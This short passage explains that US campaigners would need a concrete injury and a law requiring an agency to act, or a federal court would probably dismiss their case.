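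In the United States, the campaigners would have to show a concrete injury and identify a law that required an agency to act. Without such a law, a federal court would probably dismiss the case, even if the judge found the tests convincing.
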